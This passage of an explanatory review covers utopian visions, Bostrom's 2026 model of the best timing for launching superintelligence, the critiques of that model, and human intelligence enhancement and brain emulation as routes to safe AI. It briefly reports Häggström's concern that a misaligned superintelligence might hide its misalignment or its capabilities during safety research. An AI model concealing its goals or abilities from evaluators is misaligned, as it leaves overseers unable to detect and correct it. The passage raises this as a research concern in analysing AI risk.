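People also combine these endings. *A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes strictly obedient AI for the near term, followed by digital people with human values. These digital people would keep improving themselves so that no rogue AI could overtake them. The essay rejects a permanent halt because it would sacrifice much of the good the future could hold. Its author wants people to become posthuman partly so that they can stay in control.

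### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, collected utopias from existing books, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks almost any detailed utopia will seem dull because it lacks conflict, uniform because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, games and sport. Each sentence in a summary of the book sounded to him like an improvement on life today, yet he couldn't help imagining fake smiles and pressure not to complain.

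The most popular description in Karnofsky's survey promised freedom to do anything that didn't interfere with other people, along with enough wealth for everyone. Readers can fill vague descriptions like this with whatever they like about their own lives, but the vagueness also makes them hard to picture and not very moving. Karnofsky counts Bostrom's letter among the abstract descriptions. He thinks utopia is hard to describe, but that this doesn't show the idea is hopeless. He followed the essay with another, *Visualizing Utopia*, on how to get around the problem.

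Amodei had largely limited himself to talking about preventing disaster, a goal nearly everyone shares, but decided this was not enough. Fear motivates people, he says, but they also need something to fight for that leaves everyone better off. MacAskill thinks that without a positive vision, markets and rivalry between countries will decide what follows superintelligence. Karnofsky's reason for describing a very good future is that someone who finds the idea absurd will have trouble feeling how much is at stake.

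All three are plausible, but Karnofsky's survey doesn't test them. It measured whether strangers liked a description, and a vision that most strangers dislike could still motivate a small group for decades, as the Extropians' hopes did. But a movement that wants laws or treaties also needs public support. Amodei chose to be specific because he thought a concrete vision advances discussion more than a hedged one, even if its details are wrong. He took most of those details from medicine, where few people need persuading that a cure would be good. MacAskill's list of abundance, safety and open debate would offend fewer people than Bostrom's letter, but it has the weakness Karnofsky found in abstract utopias, since it is hard to picture living in the world it describes.

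## The argument that delay costs lives

Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring about a future like these has a reason to want it soon, because people who might have lived to see that future die every day. Bostrom touched on this in *Letter from Utopia*, and in 2026 he tried to work out how much risk avoiding those deaths could justify. His calculation assumes that dying of old age is a serious loss to the person who dies, a moral claim that many people reject.

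### Is it bad to die at ninety?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a common reason for rejecting the argument that delay costs lives, which he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, a human life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, and there is no point in pouring in more. Dying at thirty is therefore a misfortune, but someone who dies at ninety has missed little.

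He thinks people who hold this view are confusing old age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. Extra years in that condition may have little appeal, but a cure for ageing would also remove the condition. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

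This is good evidence that very old people still want to live, even in hospital, but it doesn't show that they want another thousand years. It is also slightly awkward to use in an argument for taking risks, since people so unwilling to give up a single month might not want to gamble all the months they have left.

### Whose lives count

People who agree that death at ninety is bad can still disagree about whether preventing it should wait. Their answer depends partly on whether they judge a choice only by its effects on people who exist now (a person-affecting view) or by all the good it leads to, including the lives of people not yet born (an impersonal view).

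If civilisation could flourish for a billion equally good years, waiting ten years for superintelligence would lose at most ten of them, or one part in 100 million. On the impersonal view, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million, which is a very easy condition to meet. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and later summarised it as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be best, impersonally, if they lower existential risk.

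On the person-affecting view, nearly all of the billion years no longer count, which leaves the harm that delay does to people now alive. At present rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. Bostrom had already noticed this conflict in his 2002 paper on existential risks.

The 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view throughout. Bostrom had planned to include an impersonal analysis, but he left it out because of length and says he may never write it. He also omits what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

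### The 97% threshold

Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses a bypass operation will probably die of it. He thinks humanity is in the patient's position, since 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

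His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but at that rate they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

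(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Bostrom then allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying now (1/40) and m1 the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after superintelligence is as good as it is now, this gives a threshold of 97.1%. If it is twice as good, the threshold is 98.6%. The assumed length of life matters much more than its assumed quality. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would fall to 33%.

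The 97% threshold, monstrous as it sounds, answers only the narrow question of whether launching now would give people more years of life on average than never launching. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have, but hardly anyone would give up an ordinary life for that gamble. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would even accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer, so they don't have to choose between launching today and never launching.

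### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a good launch by 5 percentage points. In that year, one person in forty dies, and about half of those who die would have survived a launch today, so the loss is a little over 1 percentage point and waiting is clearly better. But as the risk shrinks, each year of research removes less of it, while the people who die in the meantime lose more, because a launch would probably have saved them.

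More generally, let P be the current risk and λ the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

λP > m0(1 − P) − m1.

The left side is the safety gained and the right side is the loss from deaths. The small term m1 is there because people who wait live ordinary lives in the meantime, and a year of that is worth 1/1,400 of the long life they hope for. Solving for P, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

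P = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + λ).

In an appendix, Bostrom gets the same result by finding the launch date that maximizes people's expected remaining years. He converts a 10% yearly reduction in risk into a continuous rate of 0.105, so the stopping point is a risk of 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and one that starts at 20% takes 8.1 months. These waits match his table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

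If 10% is the continuous rate, the stopping point is 19.4%, and the second wait drops to three and a half months. The wait changes this much because 20% is so close to the stopping point, but the change hardly matters. In the model, someone facing a 20% risk who waits the full eight months gains less than a year on an expected 1,120. If the risk starts at 50%, however, waiting raises the average from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

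Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If the risk is 50% and research removes 90% of it each year, a wait of less than two years is best, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only 1% a year, launching at once is better, because people would die of old age while the risk barely fell. At the same slow pace, an 80% risk justifies a 14-year wait. If research doesn't reduce the risk, the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the 97% threshold applies again.

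Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant yearly death rate of one in forty would mean about 200 million deaths next year in a world of 8 billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifetime, but it spreads deaths evenly over time when most will happen decades from now. The true rate will climb as the present population ages, but for the first few years it is only about a third of Bostrom's. With the true rate, a risk that started at 20% would justify waiting several years, rather than the eight months the model gives.

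### Patience, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds several refinements. People may care less about the distant future than about next year, so he discounts the value of future years by 3% a year. Discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely affects the value of the next decade, so it favours waiting. If life after the launch is twice as good, people have more reason to hurry. Ten extra years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise get thirty than to someone who would otherwise get 1,390. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, which favours somewhat more caution.

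The table gives the best wait when research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
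| Extra years matter less to those who have many | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even if life after launch would be infinitely good, launching immediately is best only when the risk is below about 34%, assuming 3% discounting and 10% yearly safety progress. A better life after launch gives people more reason to launch soon, but it also gives them more to lose if the launch fails.

The waits in the table differ by only a few years between rows, but every launch is still very dangerous. In the bottom row, the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% and is still 20.6% at launch.

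Raising the lifespan after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a million would only move the stopping point from 18.6% to 19.2% in the basic model with 10% yearly progress. One forum reader, who called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, had claimed that the change would make the model favour launching immediately in nearly every case. Shortening the lifespan has a much larger effect. If it were 60 years, the stopping point would be 6.4%, and a 50% starting risk would justify waiting nearly 20 years. So the case for speed depends on the hope that superintelligence will extend life by centuries, though not forever. Someone who expects it to do for medicine roughly what antibiotics did should be much more patient, even if they care only about people now alive.

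The best length of delay also depends on whether medicine could defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the death rate from ageing will fall by 90% within five years. It might then be best to wait 50 years, since about as many people would die of ageing in that time as die in nine and a half years now (five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it). Another reader objected that Bostrom treats this only as a possible scenario and never estimates its likelihood, despite modelling progress in AI safety in detail. Bostrom replied that progress in life extension or cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but said, without giving numbers, that longevity medicine had advanced slowly so far and very few people sign up for cryonics. Someone who badly wants ageing cured could reasonably conclude that they should try to speed up biology.

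### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's best-known recommendation comes from a more complicated model, in which the pace of safety research changes over time. Until artificial general intelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how far their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes a "safety windfall" in the first months. In the model, research removes risk at 70% a year for about three and a half months, then at 25% a year for another year, and after that at 5% or less.

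In the first 1.3 years of a pause, a 50% risk falls to about 26%. After that, the risk falls too slowly to justify the deaths from further delay. If the technology arrives in five years, the best pause is about nine months when the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years when it is 50%. If people could also bring the arrival forward, Bostrom finds that the best choice in the 50% case is to do so by the full five years, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before the original arrival date. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before using it on a large scale.

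He also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. These tests are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can identify extremely dangerous systems. When tests are available, a rule for responding to the results works better than a launch date fixed in advance. Tests shorten the average wait in some scenarios and lengthen it in others.

Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the harbour depends heavily on the windfall, and he gives reasons for expecting one but no measurements. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or how intelligent it is. He is discussing a different claim, but such concealment would make research on the real system less informative than Bostrom assumes, just when the plan depends on it most.

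Bostrom also says that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone for 1.3 years would lose its lead before the pause ended. A pause longer than that lead would need governments or rival companies to cooperate, and he lists many ways this could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power could keep growing during the halt, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterwards. A short halt could also turn into a permanent ban, which he counts as a serious loss. Most of these are risks of badly designed pauses, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

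### The patients who cannot wait

Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time. A person with a few months to live, for example, cannot wait nine years. If a society gives extra weight to the interests of its worst-off members, as many philosophers think it should, it has an argument for going faster than the average person would choose.

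Under Bostrom's formula, people's interests can differ widely. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, a patient with a life expectancy of one year should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 90%. A child with 60 years ahead should want to wait until the risk is down to about 13%. These figures count only each person's own remaining years, but a dying grandmother may care more about the child's 60 years than her own one. Bostrom says such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people love their parents and grandparents too.

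MIRI's position implies an answer to the patients' argument. If building a superintelligence with present methods would by default kill everyone, a launch would not save the patient with a year to live, but would kill her sooner. On that estimate, delay is not responsible for the deaths that occur during it, since an early launch would not have prevented them.

Bostrom's model supports MIRI's case for delay if it assumes a risk as high as MIRI does. At a risk of 99%, the best wait in the basic model is about 16 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year, 35 years if it removes 1%, and 58 years if it removes 0.1%. If research removes none, the best choice is never to launch. At 10% yearly progress, even the patient with one year left should prefer to wait about ten months for a launch with some chance of success. So the patients' argument should persuade only people who think catastrophe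 is well short of certain, and the disagreement is mainly about how large the risk is and how fast anyone can reduce it.

The argument may also depend on how bad failure would be. Bostrom assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, but he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. One reader pointed out that failure could also be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the superintelligence kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest tolerable chance of failure in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

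### What people want besides a long life

Häggström doubts that real people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%. They would more likely find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, but it seems a reasonable guess, since few people show any interest in living that long. He is less convincing when he complains that launching at once is sometimes best in the model even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, that is true only when safety research makes no progress at all, so that waiting would achieve nothing.

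He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. A forum commenter similarly objected that the surgery comparison treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant and leaves the decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to help them choose. The comparison is still misleading in one respect, because a patient can avoid the risk of surgery by refusing it, while a single launch would put all eight billion people at risk, including those who had refused.

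The same commenter said that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love for children favours a later launch, that love for parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said that wanting the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. This is a large concession, because many existing people care whether humanity continues, and can do so without holding any theory about the value of future lives, yet the model omits this concern.

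Another reader tested how much this omission matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall by two-thirds, from 18.6% to about 6%. The sacrifice would be large, since in the model nearly 40% of the people now alive would die before the launch, against about 20% with the shorter wait. It would still be modest compared with what the impersonal view would imply.

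Another commenter argued that, by this reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on even a slim hope of immortality, since they too were all going to die, and that humanity might well not have survived to the present if they had. Bostrom replied that governments already behave more as if only living citizens counted than as if all possible future people did. For instance, they spend far less on preventing climate change than on services for the present population. He may be right about governments, but critics could answer that this is a fault governments should correct.

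One reader objected to the 97% threshold. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The reader therefore imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find it appalling, yet for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival it is better than the launch, because the 3% could have descendants. The reader concluded that the paper mainly served the few people who would accept such a trade-off.

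Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The reader was not persuaded, because Bostrom's more elaborate models also favour launching at substantial risks, and one can restate those risks too as killing a fixed share of the population. With a risk of 20%, the equivalent bargain would kill about 1.6 billion people.

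### One part of morality, or a policy?

Bostrom's general defence is that he is studying one strand of morality at a time. He says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may belong in a "moral parliament", his term for making decisions by weighing several moral views. His earlier papers isolated the impersonal view in the same way. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

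Häggström thinks this gives Bostrom a way to deny responsibility for conclusions he is promoting. He argues that publishing one analysis now and leaving another until later is itself a choice, especially if a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second analysis. The criticism has some force, because the paper's abstract mentions the person-affecting view but omits the statement that the paper prescribes no policy. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a February post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract with almost no comment. Many people will have read the argument in that form, with the surgery and harbour metaphors but without most of the qualifications.

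Häggström particularly worries that Amodei will read it. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses AI that escapes control, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, but still holds that developing more capable AI is the only way forward. Häggström commends him for writing so openly about the dangers, but objects that he plays down the theory that an AI with almost any goal would seek power and resources. Amodei's grounds are that people who build AI every day know how often neat theories fail. Häggström says that if this experience gives Amodei reason to expect a good outcome, he should set out the reasoning. He also suspects that Amodei wants the glory of leading humanity through the transition, though the essay alone cannot prove this. He fears most that someone in that position will launch a superintelligence without asking anybody else.

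## Enhanced humans and emulated brains as a route to safe AI

In Bostrom's timing model, people cannot change the pace of safety research, and waiting stops being worthwhile once that research slows down. Waiting would be worth more if people could use the time to produce better researchers. Two old transhumanist goals became safety strategies for roughly this reason. One is to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can work out how to align a superintelligence. The other is to emulate human brains before anyone builds a superhuman artificial mind, so that the first very capable minds on computers have human values.

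### Cleverer people during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date to stop the development of superintelligence, but they don't want humanity to forgo it forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created such minds, and that they both dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that they suggest a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses should help the world through the transition to superintelligence.

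In 1998, Yudkowsky argued against waiting for enhanced people because he expected them to build AIs themselves. Supporters of waiting still hear that objection.

One of those supporters is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he says he had always taken for granted that more brainpower is good, and that he set out the case about AI after several people asked whether enhancement might increase the danger. The first reason he gives is that Yudkowsky recommends enhancement. He also thinks it would be good for humanity if AI were not an issue. His hope for enhancement came before his safety argument, so the argument needs checking on its merits.

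### How to make a supergenius

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in thinking ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion is that far above average, so probably no one alive is. He thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available.

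His preferred method is germline engineering, which means starting a pregnancy from a cell whose DNA contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Researchers find these variants by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people, then add up their small effects into a polygenic score. Benson-Tilsen says existing scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ. The expected gain in intelligence is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average, multiplied by the square root of that share. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score would therefore raise intelligence by about 10 × √0.12, or 3.5 standard deviations (about 50 IQ points).

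Choosing among ordinary embryos achieves far less. If a couple has ten embryos from fertility treatment, the best is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, but siblings' scores vary only about 0.7 times as much as strangers'. The gain is 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.35 × 15, or between five and six points, and probably less in practice because the scores partly reflect family background.

Benson-Tilsen therefore looks to stronger methods. Laboratories could edit many places in a stem cell's DNA, assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes, or put cells through several rounds of the division that makes eggs and sperm, keeping the best cells each time. If researchers learn to do this with cells that grow in culture, he guesses that ten standard deviations of selection would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months.

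The main obstacle is that a cultured cell's DNA lacks the right chemical marks, which help determine which genes a cell uses. An egg and sperm supply the marks an embryo needs to develop. Researchers don't fully understand which marks are right or how to produce them, and until they do, the plan cannot produce a healthy child.

His calculation yields a gain of only 3.5 standard deviations, so average parents would need about twenty standard deviations of selection with the same score to reach seven. It also assumes that the effects keep adding up in genomes far outside the range anyone has studied. Evolution might already have made people cleverer if the drawbacks were small, which suggests that some of the gains have drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen replies that laboratories can select much more strongly than evolution did, and that some old drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more food, now hardly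 matter.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but he expects much less from most of the methods for doing so. Editing adults' brain cells might add two or three standard deviations at best, because many cells would never receive the edits and adults are past the periods in which children learn most easily. He thinks connecting distant parts of a brain with electrodes would take more than a million connections to make a major difference, while present implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record.

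### The time it takes to grow up

A child conceived in October 2026 would be born in mid-2027, turn 20 in 2047 and turn 25 in 2052. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) put the gap between birth and active research at 20 to 25 years. A prodigy might start at 16, but nobody can yet make an enhanced embryo. If the method takes five more years to develop and the researchers need ten years after turning 25 to solve alignment, they would finish around 2067.

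In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the forum user djbinder expects AI to match human abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If so, a halt would have to begin by the early 2030s and last two decades just for the first enhanced children to reach adulthood, or more than three decades on the longer schedule.

People who know the subject well disagree about whether this is feasible. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey, who had studied enhancement intensively for a few years before switching to alignment, thought there was nowhere near enough time for even one generation. Benson-Tilsen, who switched from alignment to enhancement, thinks there is probably enough time, and that delaying AI helps only if humanity has some way out at the end of the delay.

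The commenter on *New cause area* suggested reversing the order by aligning an AI first and then using it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. This plan depends on today's researchers being able to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks they can't, which is why he wants enhanced people.

### Whether cleverer people would make AI safer

In his shortest argument, Benson-Tilsen uses a test that Bostrom devised for debates about enhancement. He says that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one possible. More intelligence should therefore lower the risk. But his critics dispute the first premise. A population that was not intelligent enough to build a superintelligence would be in no danger from one.

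His better argument is that a good outcome takes more understanding than a bad one. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People who want to build any powerful superintelligence can learn from their failures until one works, while people who want a safe one may get only one attempt. He concludes that extra ability helps the careful more than the reckless. He also thinks smarter AI researchers would see the danger sooner, and that millions of geniuses curing diseases would leave less reason to build AI.

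This seems plausible under a halt that bans building superintelligence but allows alignment research. Without a halt, enhanced people might speed up both kinds of research, and the race to superintelligence could end before alignment benefited. Even under a halt, someone much cleverer than the inspectors would be better at evading them.

The commenter on *New cause area* feared "unaligned" enhanced humans even more than unaligned AI, because emotion, tribal loyalty and bias influence people. The comparison is doubtful, since a dangerous genius has only one body and, unlike an AI, cannot quickly copy himself. The commenter suggested offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept a moral enhancement, such as greater empathy, but conceded that it was hard to say who should define moral improvement. A simpler problem is that a child created to solve alignment may grow up wanting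 a different career.

Enhancement could also deepen inequality if only the rich could buy it. Benson-Tilsen wants it to be widely available, partly for safety. He thinks that a small group with exclusive access might escape society's control, and that wide access would strengthen the majority who do not want anyone to build superintelligence.

Loss of genetic diversity is a more serious concern if many people have access to enhancement. A few thousand enhanced researchers would hardly change the genetic diversity of eight billion people, but if most parents chose the same variants, an unforeseen side effect or a new disease could harm a large part of a generation. Intelligence depends on so many variants that different genomes can reach the same score, but stronger selection leaves fewer combinations that do.

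The word "eugenics" comes up in nearly every discussion of the subject, and some religious and political supporters of a halt reject the technology altogether. Defenders usually answer that twentieth-century eugenics relied on state coercion, while parents today would choose for their own children. That answer suits a service that prevents inherited disease better than a plan to produce a team of supergeniuses, because those children would be created to serve the plan's purpose. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a guide to projects seeking money for enhancement, counts disease prevention as a strong separate reason to develop the technology. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the baby cannot consent, but replies that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity.

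### How to copy a brain

Emulation offers another way to get abler minds that care about people, and some AI safety researchers have taken it seriously. The researcher known as davidad presented an uploading plan at a Foresight Institute workshop, and Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI later joined a debate about it, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

The standard account of brain emulation is the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, divides emulation into scanning the brain, translating the scan into a working model, and supplying enough computing power to run the model. Before the scan, technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals. They cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under a microscope. Software traces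 each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one behaves. Modellers have to write equations for each neuron's behaviour and adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings from living brains. They then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's. The scan destroys the brain, so a person would have to die before anyone could emulate them.

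*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation, which is important for safety. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation gives them for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, an imitation of a kind person could behave kindly only in situations like those in its training data, so the safety plan needs an emulation.

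### What researchers can do with flies and mice

On 3 September 2026, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Cambridge and Google published a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map covers 166,700 neurons, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of checking by hand. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports more than 300 million connections.

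Within two days, a graduate student at Georgia Tech had used the map and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to steer a virtual fly around Minecraft. Similar demonstrations followed, including a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, responded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find did not simulate the full path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

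More careful work has also had only partial success. In 2024, a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain and got activity much like that of a feeding fly. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the model was silent and that it could not fly, learn or court a mate. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a virtual body and would emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part.

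A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation. Schons attributes this mainly to a lack of data about what the neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them, for a few minutes, in worms that cannot move.

Nobody has finished mapping a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, but the estimated cost has fallen a lot. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the work would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. Researchers can swell the tissue to twenty times its normal size, give each neuron its own colour, and leave much of the checking to an AI system from Google.

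In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated about 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell.

### Whether emulations would come in time

Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but he says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Even Schons's optimistic human date is about when a child conceived now would turn 20, so emulation does not shorten the halt. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but he is now less sure that it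 would, given how quickly AI is developing.

Brain emulation could arrive sooner if AI reached human level and then stopped improving. Djbinder estimates that human-level AI could help produce a human emulation in about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically in a year or more. Neurons take one to three months to mature in the laboratory, at least one mouse would have to go through the whole process first, and preparing a human brain takes weeks even with unlimited equipment. The 1.3-year pause that Bostrom's model favours when the starting risk is 50% would only just be long enough.

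Even then, emulated researchers would be expensive. Djbinder estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a human. An hour of its thinking would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with $200 for a well-paid human expert. Djbinder made these rough estimates with an AI system's help, but the cost would have to be 40 times too high for the emulation to be as cheap as the expert.

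### Whether the research would speed up AI instead

Bostrom discussed emulation as a safety strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant part, lists his reasons for doubting the strategy. Work on emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Its builders would then have a powerful system that they understood poorly and that lacked human values.

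He also doubted that success would bring the supposed advantages. People understand how humans behave, but not how a modified emulation would. An emulation accurate enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to keep its values, and human nature may not be a good model anyway. People might also go on to build artificial superintelligence, which would put the world through a second dangerous transition. He thought emulation would probably make the second transition safer, but that its overall effect was unclear. He thought the case for emulation was stronger for people who were pessimistic about controlling AI by other means.

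*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later forum post, makes the first point more strongly. It argues that solving nearly all the problems would be excellent, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad because the partial results would help AI developers. It also argues that a research programme is much more likely to end in that range. One reply agreed about emulation research in general but made an exception for mapping connections across whole brains.

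Djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience contributes little to AI and this would be a small part of neuroscience. The money would also speed up emulation by about a third of a month, which would matter only if a halt to AI development were in force and collapsed in that interval. Djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that the world could then agree on a halt. After allowing for the unlikely timing, the estimated reduction in existential risk is about three in a million. The argument that the spending is too small to speed up AI much would be weaker for a programme large enough to reduce risk substantially.

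### Copies with human values and human interests

Emulations appeal mainly because they would start with human values, but those values may be especially hard to copy. Benson-Tilsen points out that the deeper parts of the brain, which have most to do with what people care about, are more varied in structure than the outer cortex and would take more work to model.

Learning is another weak point, because most current models keep the strength of each connection fixed, so they can process information for a short time but cannot form new memories. Djbinder notes that the biological rules for changing those connections are sensitive to drugs, hormones and sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years of medication, and djbinder thinks it quite possible that an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane".

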